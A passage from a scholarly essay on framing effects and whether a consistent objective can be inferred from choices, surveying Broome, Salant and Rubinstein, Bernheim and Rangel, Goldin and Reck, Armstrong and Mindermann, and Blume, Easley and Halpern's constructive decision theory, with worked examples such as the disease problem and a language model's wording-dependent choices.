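In *Framing-Effects*, Bourgeois-Gironde proposes that a defining feature of framing effects is that a person can realise two propositions are equivalent and still not treat them as interchangeable when choosing. Under Fisher's principle, this is excusable only if the wording gives the person information about the context.

Event splitting is again a difficult case, because someone who doesn't notice that the merged and split forms describe the same gambles seems to meet Fisher's conditions, at least on a literal reading. Fisher acknowledges in a note that people don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and that her principle may need further work to deal with this.

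An observer can still say that Birnbaum's participants all wanted more money and misjudged which gamble was likelier to provide it, as did many of Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' participants. The observer can then keep the objective, but it no longer explains why people choose differently in the two forms. That requires a separate account of why people misjudge the gambles in one form but not the other, and why training helps so little.

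### Gains and losses as part of the outcome

Even if the shopper knows exactly what is in the packet and infers nothing from the label, an observer can object that the experimenter has defined the outcomes too coarsely. If two people each receive a $400 bonus, but one expected $300 and the other $500, the first is pleased and the second disappointed. Anyone who cares about disappointment can value these outcomes differently without contradiction.

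The finer outcome is a pair (x, r), where x is the result and r is the reference point from which the person judges it. In prospect theory, value depends on the difference between x and r. In the disease problem, r is 600 deaths under the gain wording and no deaths under the loss wording. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* describes the experimenter's wording as a public tool for influencing the chooser's private frame. If r is part of the outcome, the two wordings offer different outcomes, and a fixed objective over such pairs can fit both choices.

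But an observer who can set r freely for each wording can explain almost any change, so something other than the choices has to determine it. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a rule in 2006. In their model, a result x is worth

m(x) + μ(m(x) − m(r)),

where m is its ordinary value and μ is the extra pleasure or pain of doing better or worse than the reference point. The reference point is what the person recently expected to get. An observer can often find out what people expected, so the model makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

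Treating the reference point r as what people expect does little to explain the disease problem. Both versions begin by telling readers that the disease is expected to kill 600 people. If r is that expectation, the sure option is a gain of 200 lives in both versions, whether it is described as 200 people saved or 400 people dying. If readers instead expect the result of the programme they plan to choose, that result is also the same in both versions. The wording could matter only by changing what people expect, and it gives them no reason to change their expectations.

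The money problem from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suits the model better. A person who has got used to being $500 richer may really feel the loss of $100, while someone who has got used to being $300 richer enjoys gaining it. But participants who only imagine the money for a minute may not form such expectations.

### Agamemnon at Aulis

Some people know all the facts and still seem to have good reason to see one act in two ways. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends framing effects of this kind in his book *Frame It Again* (2020) and in a 2022 article in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play. His fleet is stuck at Aulis, and the goddess Artemis will let it sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people, but he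 would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

In the notation used for the beef, this is

V(follow Artemis) > V(fail the fleet) > V(murder Iphigenia),

where p sends the first and last descriptions to the same outcome. No outcome objective can fit these preferences, and they don't come from missing information. Bermúdez thinks they can nevertheless be rational. Each description draws attention to reasons that really do apply to the act, and a neutral phrase such as "causing Iphigenia's death" would leave most of them out. As McKenzie and colleagues explain, he sees the ability to consider a conflict from several perspectives as an essential part of rationality. He applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but doesn't use it to explain simple problems like the disease problem.

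The journal published Bermúdez's article together with responses from other researchers, including Fisher's *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*. In her 2023 article, Fisher challenges one of Bermúdez's motives, to bring the theory of rational choice closer to what people do. If many apparent framing effects are reasonable responses to different information, they don't violate a properly stated principle of invariance, and there is less need to restrict the principle. She accepts that Bermúdez has other arguments, which this reply doesn't address.

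Sher and McKenzie (2022) suggest that conflicts of value can leave a person's preferences incomplete. On that view, Agamemnon has two ways of evaluating the sacrifice and no principle for deciding between them. He would then have no overall preference between sacrificing Iphigenia and failing the fleet, rather than two opposite preferences.

Specifying the outcomes in more detail doesn't help the observer here either. The sacrifice kills Agamemnon's daughter, obeys a goddess and frees the fleet, whatever he calls it, so a full account of the outcome includes all three facts under either description. An outcome objective assigns a single value to all three together, and that value is either above or below the value of failing the fleet. To get two values, the observer would have to make the description itself part of the outcome.

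### When every difference counts

The mathematics allows "lean-labelled beef" and "fat-labelled beef" to be separate outcomes, worth 6 and 4, with chicken at 5. But the same method works for any behaviour. We can define each outcome to include the option chosen and the full text of the problem, then assign 1 to whatever the agent chose in each problem and 0 to everything it turned down. No outcome appears in two differently worded problems, so the values can never conflict. An agent who picks the second option whenever the text has an odd number of letters, or who chooses by astrology, is then maximising a fixed objective.

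An objective like this has the same defect as the freely chosen defaults in models with a reference distribution. It also can't be used to predict choices in the next problem, because the outcomes there don't yet have values. Attaching only an option's own label to the outcome is less extreme, because an agent would still have to rank the labelled options consistently across menus, but it gives up description invariance completely.

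The philosopher John Broome discussed a similar problem about transitivity in his 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?*. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, since only the second is cowardly. With four outcomes instead of three, there is no circle. But if he may always draw such distinctions, no set of preferences could violate transitivity.

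Broome answers that an observer should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, the two count as different outcomes. Otherwise, he has to be indifferent between them, and his preferences are circular after all.

The same rule can sort the framing effects. Suppose the word "fat" spoils a shopper's dinner, even though she knows the meat is the same. Enjoyment is a good reason for a preference, so the observer may count the two dinners as different outcomes. In the disease problem, the same number of people live or die under either wording, and the decision-maker's feelings about the word "die" seem a poor reason to gamble with their lives. In Birnbaum's gambles, a $96 prize is worth the same whether it appears on one line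 or two. Under the rule, the reversals in these last two cases therefore still violate invariance.

These verdicts depend on judgements about what is worth caring about, which can't be read off the choices themselves. Broome was arguing against a moderate version of David Hume's view of reason, on which rationality requires consistent preferences but doesn't determine what anyone should prefer. That position is unstable if consistency means something only once we know which preferences are rational. Fisher's third condition depends on the same kind of judgement, since applying it means deciding whether a difference would justify a different evaluation. She notes that people's intuitions about this may vary.

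An observer trying to infer someone's values from their behaviour is in a similar position to the moderate Humean. If she counts every difference that affects the agent's choices, any behaviour will fit some objective. If she counts only the differences she considers reasonable, the objective depends partly on her own standards. Suppose two observers watch the shopper choose the lean-labelled beef over the chicken, and the chicken over the fat-labelled beef. One thinks it is reasonable to want a pleasant label and concludes that the shopper has a consistent objective, while the other thinks it is unreasonable and concludes that she has none. More records of the same kind of choice would not settle which observer is right.

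## Can a partial objective be recovered from choices that survive redescription?

An observer who can't decide which differences between outcomes are reasonable can settle for a partial objective. It keeps the comparisons that come out the same under every wording and leaves the others open.

### Choices that hold in every frame

The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, gave this idea a formal setting. Here A is a menu of options and f is a frame, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or the option that a shop selects by default. An *extended choice function* c(A, f) gives the option that the agent chooses from A in frame f. Someone who sees the agent's choices but not the frames can learn only

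C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some frame f},

the set of options that the agent chooses from A in at least one frame. Option x *beats* option y if c({x, y}, f) = x for every f, so that the agent takes x over y however anyone presents the pair.

The shopper from the coin test provides an example with three options. Suppose she ranks them like this under the two beef labels:

| Label on the beef | First | Second | Third |
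|---|---|---|---|
| "75% lean" | beef | chicken with coin | plain chicken |
| "25% fat" | chicken with coin | plain chicken | beef |

She chooses chicken with a coin over plain chicken under both labels, but her choices in the other two pairs change with the label. When all three options are on sale, she takes the beef under one label and the chicken with the coin under the other. A partial ranking with only the one stable comparison allows both choices and rules out the plain chicken, if she may choose any option that no other option on the menu beats.

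Salant and Rubinstein prove when such a ranking exists. Their Proposition 1 has two conditions:

1. Within each frame, the agent follows some ordering of all the options, which may differ from frame to frame.
2. If the agent chooses x from menu A in one frame and from menu B in the same or another frame, there is a frame in which it chooses x from the two menus combined.

Each C(A) is the set of options in A that are unbeaten under a single transitive ranking, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, if and only if a choice function that meets both conditions could have produced these sets.

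Proposition 2 covers complete rankings, which have no gaps but may include ties. It keeps the first condition and strengthens the second. If the agent chooses x from A in some frame and y from B in some frame, and y is also in A, then there must be a frame in which it chooses x from the combined menu. The shopper violates this condition. Under the fat label she takes plain chicken over beef, and under the lean label she takes beef over chicken with a coin, but she never takes plain chicken when all three are available. A complete ranking would have to rank beef equal to both kinds of chicken, which would make the coin worthless.

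Sometimes not even a partial ranking can reproduce a person's choices. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who ranks three options, x above y above z, and picks the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. This person chooses y over z in a good mood and y over x in a bad mood, so neither x nor z is always chosen over y. Yet they never choose y from all three, which violates the second condition.

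A ranking that fits the choices may still be hard to interpret. For example, someone might consider only the first few options they notice and choose the best of them. The frame is the number of options they have time to consider. In the ranking that survives changes of frame, one option beats another only if it is both better and easier to notice. This ranking would be the same if the order of noticing and the order of preference were swapped, so we can't tell from it which order is the preference.

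The two conditions are needed because hidden frames can otherwise account for any choices, as Salant and Rubinstein's Observation 1 shows. Given any list of the options that an agent sometimes chooses from each menu, we can define one frame for each option x. In that frame, the agent picks x if the list includes it for that menu, and otherwise picks another option listed for that menu. Together, these frames reproduce the whole list. So if an observer can't see the frames and assumes nothing about them, no choices could refute the claim that frames explain the agent's behavior.

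### Where the ranking stops

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a similar relation that uses menus of every size. They write x P\* y if the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever the menu or frame.

This relation can't form a cycle, because the agent has to choose something from every menu. If x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x, then P\* would rule out every option on a menu of just those three. Choices between pairs can still form a cycle. Suppose someone takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, and takes a when all three are available. Then P\* ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available.

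Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P\* ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice. To rank more pairs, an observer has to treat at least one of the agent's choices as a mistake.

The drawback is that P\* gives no guidance where the wording matters most. The disease problem, for example, has only two programmes, and a person whose choice switches with the wording has chosen each over the other, so P\* ranks neither above the other and the partial objective is empty.

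The relation also depends on what the observer counts as part of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which features of a choice would stay the same if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a friend picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The moment when a person chooses belongs to the frame, because its meaning changes when someone else chooses. By this test, the word "saved" in the disease problem is also part of the frame. Broome instead asks whether a difference gives someone a good reason for a preference. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places.

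To rank more pairs, the observer can discard some choices as poor evidence, perhaps because the presentation confused people. Discarding the merged form of Birnbaum's gambles, for example, would let P\* rank the dominant gamble above the dominated one for everyone who chose correctly in the split form. Discarding choices is harder to justify in other cases. If someone plans to eat fruit the next day but then takes cake, one observer may trust the plan because temptation was still far away, while another may trust the later choice because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices can't settle such a dispute.

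Both relations assume a definite choice in each frame, so they need adjusting for language models, which may give different answers to the same prompt. A single stray choice of y would stop x from beating it. An observer could instead count x as beating y if the model chooses x more than half the time in every frame. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini has no ranking of the reserve fund options, because it usually chose the safe option under one wording and the gamble under the other.

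### People who choose against the frame

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to learn about a whole population from its consistent choosers. The difficulty is that each person usually sees only one frame, so nobody knows who the consistent choosers are. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't change what people prefer.
2. The people in each frame are alike on average, as random assignment would ensure.
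3. Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

In the disease problem, the fourth assumption means that nobody takes the gamble under gain wording and the sure option under loss wording. It lets the observer identify consistent choosers from a single answer. The loss wording pushes people towards the gamble, so the 22% who took the sure option anyway would also take it under gain wording. Likewise, the 28% who gambled under gain wording would also gamble under loss wording. Hence

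share of consistent choosers = 0.22 + 0.28 = 0.50

share of them who prefer the sure option = 0.22/0.50 = 0.44.

So half the people are consistent, and 44% of those prefer the sure option. (The random-error model also required exactly 44% of people to prefer it, but the two figures agree only because the gap between the groups is exactly 50 points.)

If some people do switch in the opposite direction, the calculation wrongly counts them as consistent and adds equal numbers to each side, which pulls the estimate towards one half. The true figure would then be below 44%. For example, it would be 42% if people's choices under the two wordings were independent.

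Everyone in the other half could prefer the sure option, or everyone in it could prefer the gamble. The share of all people who prefer the sure option could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 72%, and a majority could favour either programme. To narrow this range, the observer has to ask whether consistent choosers resemble everybody else. They may not, since people who care more about the result may also pay less attention to the wording.

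One way to check is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want, perhaps by giving them more time. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for an internet company that asks customers to share their data. At first, 40% share when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out, so 75% are consistent. If a simpler form changed those figures to 45% and 50%, then 95% would be consistent. Of the 20% of customers who became consistent, 5 points would be people who agree to share, so a quarter of this group prefer sharing, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start.

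Goldin and Reck apply their method to real data from a large health care and insurance firm, which changed its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, new employees had to opt in, and 49.1% joined. Afterwards, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. By the same arithmetic as before, 63.2% of employees are consistent and 77.7% of those prefer to enrol. What this implies for everyone else depends on a further assumption:

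| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They are no keener to enrol than consistent employees | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have less at stake | 56% | 69% |

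In groups where more employees chose consistently, more also preferred to enrol, so the consistent employees probably don't represent the rest. If some employees chose the opposite of the default, whatever it was, the data would show only that at least 35% of all employees prefer to enrol.

The third assumption, that consistent choices reveal preferences, is the most doubtful. Goldin and Reck point out that it fails when people make the same mistake in both frames. An employee might turn down the pension under either default because of a weakness for spending now. Applying the same formula to Birnbaum's average rates for the merged and split forms of his gambles (64.3% and 12.2%) would classify 48% of people as consistent and imply that a quarter of them really prefer the worse gamble. More likely, some of them misread both forms or chose carelessly. The formula doesn't allow for random slips,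 so it counts them as preferences.

### Is there a preference underneath?

Goldin and Reck's estimates for the whole workforce assume that even an employee who follows the default has a definite preference about the pension. Goldin and Reck allow that such people may have no preference that matters, in which case the analysis should cover only the consistent choosers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there is no general reason to expect such a hidden preference.

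*Preference purification* tries to work out what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Some critics say that it treats a human being as an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They argue that purification works only if people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that the best psychological theories explain choices without such a capacity. They don't claim that economists literally believe in an inner agent.

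In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it. Others, who chose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. If losing something attracts more attention than gaining it, that explains the difference without making either figure the true value.

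To test whether better reasoning would help, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then give him perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control, but leave his feelings as they are. Joe now knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but his reasons may still not settle which matters more. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination to take whichever is at the front, so his choices could still depend on the display.

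Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as accidentally picking a more expensive tariff for the same electricity. Birnbaum's gambles are similar, because almost everyone would rather have more money. We have no comparable standard for judging Joe's choice between pleasure and health.

The criticism applies less to P\* than to Goldin and Reck's estimates for people who follow the default. Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by what people choose, without assuming a hidden objective, and they leave conflicting choices unranked. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) argues that their approach survives Sugden's criticism if economists rethink why they base welfare on choices. But an observer who discards some choices because the person's reasoning was impaired still needs to say what unimpaired reasoning would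 look like.

Hausman (2016) replied in *On the Econ within* that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts about the actual Joe are enough to show that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and that he would rather have fruit.

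*'On the Econ within'*, a rejoinder by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), adds some details to Joe's story. Joe also values small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but if he had been unable to afford it in the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments reflects his true self may not help, because his response could depend on where he is when he answers.

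A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022), drops the idea that purified preferences come from a process in the person's head. It defines them as the preferences of a hypothetical version of the person whose attitudes are consistent with one another but otherwise as close as possible to the real person's. This definition needs no inner agent, because the standard of consistency comes from outside the person. The article acknowledges that several consistent versions may be equally close. A single reversal in the disease problem seems to be an example. One version of the person takes the sure option under both wordings, and another takes the gamble under both. Each changes one of the person's actual answers, so closeness alone gives no reason to prefer either.

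Alternatively, people may evaluate aspects of options without ever forming an overall ranking. In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) suggests that the mental states behind choices are often partial evaluations, concerned with particular features of an option. Joe could then have stable views about health and about pleasure but no stable ranking of cake and fruit.

Even choices that never change with the frame may not show what someone wants. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a person who has a clear idea of what would make them happy but consistently acts to minimise their happiness. The cause might be a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. The ranking that perfectly fits this person's choices is the reverse of what they want.

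### Separating the objective from the errors

This imaginary person illustrates a general problem, which researchers also face when they try to teach machines human goals from human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* g, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer who knows exactly how the agent behaves in every situation knows the combined result, g(R), but neither part separately.

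Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. They prove it in one step, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because some of the simplest are useless. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. One useless explanation combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that just reproduces the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and adds a planner that always picks the highest immediate reward. A program that describes the true planner and reward can also compute the agent's behaviour, and a few more instructions will turn that behaviour into either of these explanations. They therefore can't be much more complex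 than the true one, as long as the programming language can express the extra instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that any realistic account of a human is considerably more complex than these two, because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

A second result bears directly on framing. For any planner g, define an opposite planner g⁻ that treats each reward as its negative, so that g⁻(R) = g(−R). Then

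g⁻(−R) = g(R).

Reversing both the objective and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little complexity. Here are three explanations of someone who takes the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording:

| Objective | Planner |
|---|---|
| The sure option is better | Picks the better option under gain wording and the worse one under loss wording |
| The gamble is better | Picks the worse option under gain wording and the better one under loss wording |
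| Neither is better | Picks the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording |

All three explanations fit the choices perfectly. In the first, the gain wording reveals the true preference and the loss wording causes an error. The second reverses this, so the loss wording reveals the true preference and the gain wording causes the error. Neither the choices nor a preference for simplicity is enough to determine which explanation is correct.

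The same reversal applies to people who choose consistently. Someone who takes the sure option under both wordings may prefer it, or may, like Rubinstein and Salant's imaginary person, really prefer the gamble. Goldin and Reck exclude the second possibility by assumption. Their assumption is usually sensible, but the choices don't support it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. With Birnbaum's gambles, assuming that people want more money is enough to show that the split form reveals their preference more reliably than the merged form. In the disease problem, assuming that people want to save lives is not enough, because both programmes save 200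 people on average. The observer would also need an assumption about how much risk people ought to accept with other people's lives. Trusting only the most complete description wouldn't solve the problem either, since DeKay's participants still responded to the choice of verb when both versions gave all the numbers.

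## Can the objective be defined over descriptions instead of outcomes?

An observer can also drop the map p from descriptions to outcomes and assign values to the descriptions themselves. If the shopper chooses lean-labelled beef over chicken, and chicken over fat-labelled beef, then values of 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices. Whenever an agent can rank a finite list of descriptions from best to worst, the observer can build a utility function by giving higher numbers to higher-ranked descriptions and equal numbers to ties.

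This *description objective* excludes some behaviour. These values imply that the shopper will take the lean-labelled packet if the shop offers both, but she might notice that the beef is the same and be indifferent. The disease problem doesn't allow even this test. People compare its four descriptions in two separate pairs, so some ranking of the four fits any combination of answers.

An observer who assigns a value to each whole description separately also cannot infer the value of a new one. The same difficulty arose when outcomes included the full text of the problem. To make that inference, the observer has to break descriptions into parts and specify how the parts affect the choice.

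### Options as small programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, define the objective over descriptions by treating options as programs in a very simple programming language. Unlike Savage's acts, these programs are strings of symbols, so two can differ even if they would do the same thing.

The language has two ingredients. *Primitive choices* are simple actions such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". *Tests* are sentences that may be true or false, such as "the broker recommends IBM", and the agent can combine them using "and" and "not". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then

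if t then a else b

is also a choice. Since a and b can be programs themselves, an option can contain many conditions.

The agent also has a *theory*, AX, which is the set of tests it takes for granted. Suppose the basic tests are "it is raining" and "the streets are wet". These can be true or false in four combinations, and Blume and colleagues call each combination an *atom*. An agent whose theory includes "if it is raining, the streets are wet" rules out the atom with rain and dry streets, which leaves three. In each remaining atom, a program leads to exactly one primitive choice.

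The main axiom, *cancellation*, concerns two lists of programs, a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ. Suppose that in every atom the theory allows, both lists lead to the same primitive choices, each the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order. If the agent finds aᵢ at least as good as bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, it must find bₙ at least as good as aₙ. Since the two lists provide the same choices overall, any advantage the first list has in the earlier pairs must be offset in the last pair.

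Transitivity follows from comparing the list a, b, c with the list b, c, a. The axiom also implies what Tversky and Kahneman call cancellation, the simpler principle that a choice between "if t then a else c" and "if t then b else c" can't depend on c. So the model keeps cancellation, which Allais attacked, and relaxes the principle that framing effects violate.

Blume and colleagues prove that an agent who can compare all the programs on offer satisfies cancellation if and only if an observer can construct

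1. a set of states, in which every test in the agent's theory is true,
2. a set of outcomes, with an interpretation of each program as a function from states to outcomes, and
3. a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, such that the agent prefers whichever program has the higher expected utility.

The states can be the atoms that the theory allows. If the agent leaves some pairs of programs unranked, a slightly stronger form of cancellation gives a similar result with several combinations of probability and utility. The agent finds one program at least as good as another when it ranks at least as high under every combination.

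Savage's system takes the states and outcomes as given. Here the observer derives them from preferences over texts, so they need not match what the experimenter thinks the texts describe.

### Lung cancer without the arithmetic

Blume and colleagues apply the model to the lung-cancer problem, in which radiation was more popular when the figures counted deaths instead of survivors. Let t₁ be the test that the survival table is true. It combines sentences such as "90 of 100 surgery patients live through the treatment". Let t₂ be the test that the mortality table is true, which combines sentences such as "10 of 100 surgery patients die during the treatment". In the survival frame, the person compares

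if t₁ then surgery else a

if t₁ then radiation else a,

where a is any third choice. The mortality frame has the same two programs with t₂ in place of t₁.

Nothing in the language connects "90 live" with "10 die". A person who makes the connection has a theory that includes it, for every number in the tables. If the theory omits it, there are atoms in which one table is true and the other false. The following invented figures show how one set of probabilities and utilities can then produce a reversal:

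| Survival table | Mortality table | Probability | Utility of surgery minus utility of radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.2 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.3 | +10 |
| False | True | 0.3 | −10 |
| False | False | 0.2 | 0 |

If the survival table is true, only the first two rows are possible, and surgery is better by (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 6 on average. If the mortality table is true, radiation is better by 6. The person therefore chooses surgery in the survival frame and radiation in the mortality frame, while maximising expected utility in both.

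Adding the connection to the theory removes the two middle rows. To see that cancellation then forbids a reversal, compare these lists:

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| if t₁ then surgery else a | if t₁ then radiation else a |
| if t₂ then radiation else a | if t₂ then surgery else a |

Each list leads to surgery once and radiation once when both tables are true, and to *a* twice when both are false. By cancellation, a person who prefers surgery in the survival frame can't prefer radiation in the mortality frame. Without the connection, there is also an atom in which only the survival table is true. In that atom, the first list leads to surgery and *a*, while the second leads to radiation and *a*, so cancellation doesn't apply.

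The choices do not determine the probabilities in the first table, because they depend only on each row's probability multiplied by its difference in utility. This product is +3 in the second row and −3 in the third, so probabilities of 0.01 and differences of +300 and −300 would give the same choices. The proof of the theorem uses this freedom. It defines an outcome as a primitive choice together with the atom in which the agent makes it, assigns the atoms any positive probabilities, and adjusts the utilities to fit.

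Blume and colleagues suggest measuring framing bias by the probability that exactly one of two equivalent tests is true. In the invented example this probability is 60%, but the same choices fit almost any figure. They accept that the split into beliefs and desires makes sense only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

Money can provide that justification. Another of their theorems assumes that the outcomes are given in advance, that programs can include randomisation, and that the agent ranks the outcomes the same way whichever tests are true. If the agent can also compare every pair of programs, the observer can offer bets to find the probability the agent gives to a test being true. For example, an agent who is indifferent between winning the best prize if t is true and winning it with a known 30% chance gives t a probability of 30%.

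Such bets would be a hard test for the lung-cancer explanation. Someone with the probabilities in the table should pay a good price for a bet that wins if exactly one of the two tables is true. Probably no one would buy it, least of all the physicians in the original experiment, because the question itself would remind them of the arithmetic. To save the explanation, the observer has to treat AX as what a person has in mind while reading one version of the problem, and accept that it can change when someone asks about both.

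### When the agent knows that two descriptions are equivalent

Blume and colleagues also prove a version of description invariance for the model, in Proposition 5. If two programs are equivalent according to the agent's own theory, the agent must be indifferent between them. Equivalent programs lead to the same primitive choice in every atom that the theory allows, so applying cancellation once, to two lists with one program each, shows that each program is at least as good as the other.

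So an agent in this model can respond to wording only if it doesn't accept that the wordings are equivalent. The model therefore doesn't describe Agamemnon, or the people in McKenzie and colleagues' study who still thought their conflicting answers were reasonable after learning that only the wording differed.

An observer could still fit these cases by leaving the equivalence out of AX, but AX would then no longer describe what the person accepts. It would be another free setting, like the defaults that an observer can adjust to fit any choice probabilities.

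### Missing the logical consequences

So far, the agent may lack facts about the world, but it still has to know logic. Even with an empty theory, it must be indifferent between winning a prize if "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is true and winning it if

not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))

is true. These conditions are logically equivalent, though few people would notice.

Lipman (1999) gives a simpler example in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*. An agent can have $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit isn't 1. Since this follows from the definition of a square root, the box contains $200 in every logically possible state, and standard theory cannot represent the agent's doubt. An agent who thinks all ten digits are equally likely would expect the box to contain 0.9 × $200 = $180 on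 average, but might still take the $100 out of caution.

To represent this doubt, Lipman adds *impossible worlds*, states in which the digit is 1 even though logic rules it out. The observer infers these worlds from the agent's choices instead of choosing them in advance. If the agent takes the $100, it considers an empty box possible, so the model must include an impossible world where the box is empty. The agent therefore doesn't have to compare bets on every possible contradiction. Letting each of the first 10,000 digits be anything from 0 to 9 would already require at least 100,000 states.

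Blume and colleagues use the same device, allowing states in which a test and its negation are both true, or neither is. It applies naturally to Birnbaum's gambles, because many people misread the odds in the merged form. But Proposition 5 still holds for any equivalences that remain, and Lipman explicitly excludes agents who know that two pieces of information are equivalent and still react to them differently.

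### Instructions that leave something open

The primitive choices in Blume and colleagues' programs have no internal structure, so wording matters mainly in the tests. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, put sentences into the actions too. Their basic action, do(φ), makes the sentence φ true. One example is a choice between raising the minimum wage to $15 and doing nothing. The sentence fixes the wage but leaves open whether businesses will close or replace workers with machines.

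In their model, the agent fills in what the sentence leaves open. For each state, it picks the closest state in which φ is true. They borrow this idea from Robert Stalnaker's account of "if it had been the case that…". The agent's preferences determine what counts as closest. For example, if the agent is indifferent between "do A or B" and "do A", the observer infers that A is at least as close as B.

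The theorem adds three axioms to cancellation. First, an instruction to make a sentence true only if it is already true must be as good as doing nothing. Second, in any fully specified situation, the agent must treat a vague instruction as equivalent to one of the more precise instructions it covers. Third, closeness must be transitive. Given these axioms, an observer can represent the agent as settling the details of each instruction and then maximising expected utility. Two agents with the same values and beliefs can still choose differently if they settle the details differently.

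This could describe readers who take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. It is less useful for explaining the framing effect that DeKay found with complete descriptions, which leave readers little to fill in.

Bjorndahl and Halpern also imagine people reacting differently to a rule that every citizen must receive at least $15 for each hour worked and a rule that every business owner must pay at least that much. Their framework allows this if the two rules are separate items in the agent's language, but it doesn't allow different reactions to sentences that are equivalent by logic alone. If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, the axiom about vague instructions makes do(φ) and do(ψ) equally good in every fully specified situation.

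### How finely a description divides the possibilities

*Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) models an agent whose probabilities depend on which events a description lists. For example, one health insurance contract might have a single line for surgery, while another gives the same terms on two lines, one for laminotomies (a type of back operation) and one for all other surgeries. A customer who had never thought of laminotomies might pay more for the second contract.

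Each event E has a weight ν(E). If a description divides the possibilities into events E₁, …, Eₙ, the agent's probability for one of them is its share of the total weight:

probability of Eᵢ = ν(Eᵢ) / (ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)).

The agent then maximises expected utility using these probabilities and a fixed utility function. If the weight of an event always equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the description makes no difference. Otherwise, splitting an event can change its probability.

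Ahn and Ergin illustrate this with a mistake by the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought that the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin was 2/3. He listed three possibilities and considered them equally likely. Suppose an agent gives every listed event a weight of 1, values money in proportion to the amount, and can have either $65 for certain or a bet that pays $90 if at least one head comes up:

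| Events in the description | Probability of at least one head | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss; tails then heads; no heads | 2/3 | $60 |
| Two heads; heads then tails; tails then heads; no heads | 3/4 | $67.50 |

The agent takes the $65 under the first description and the bet under the second. Its utility for money never changes.

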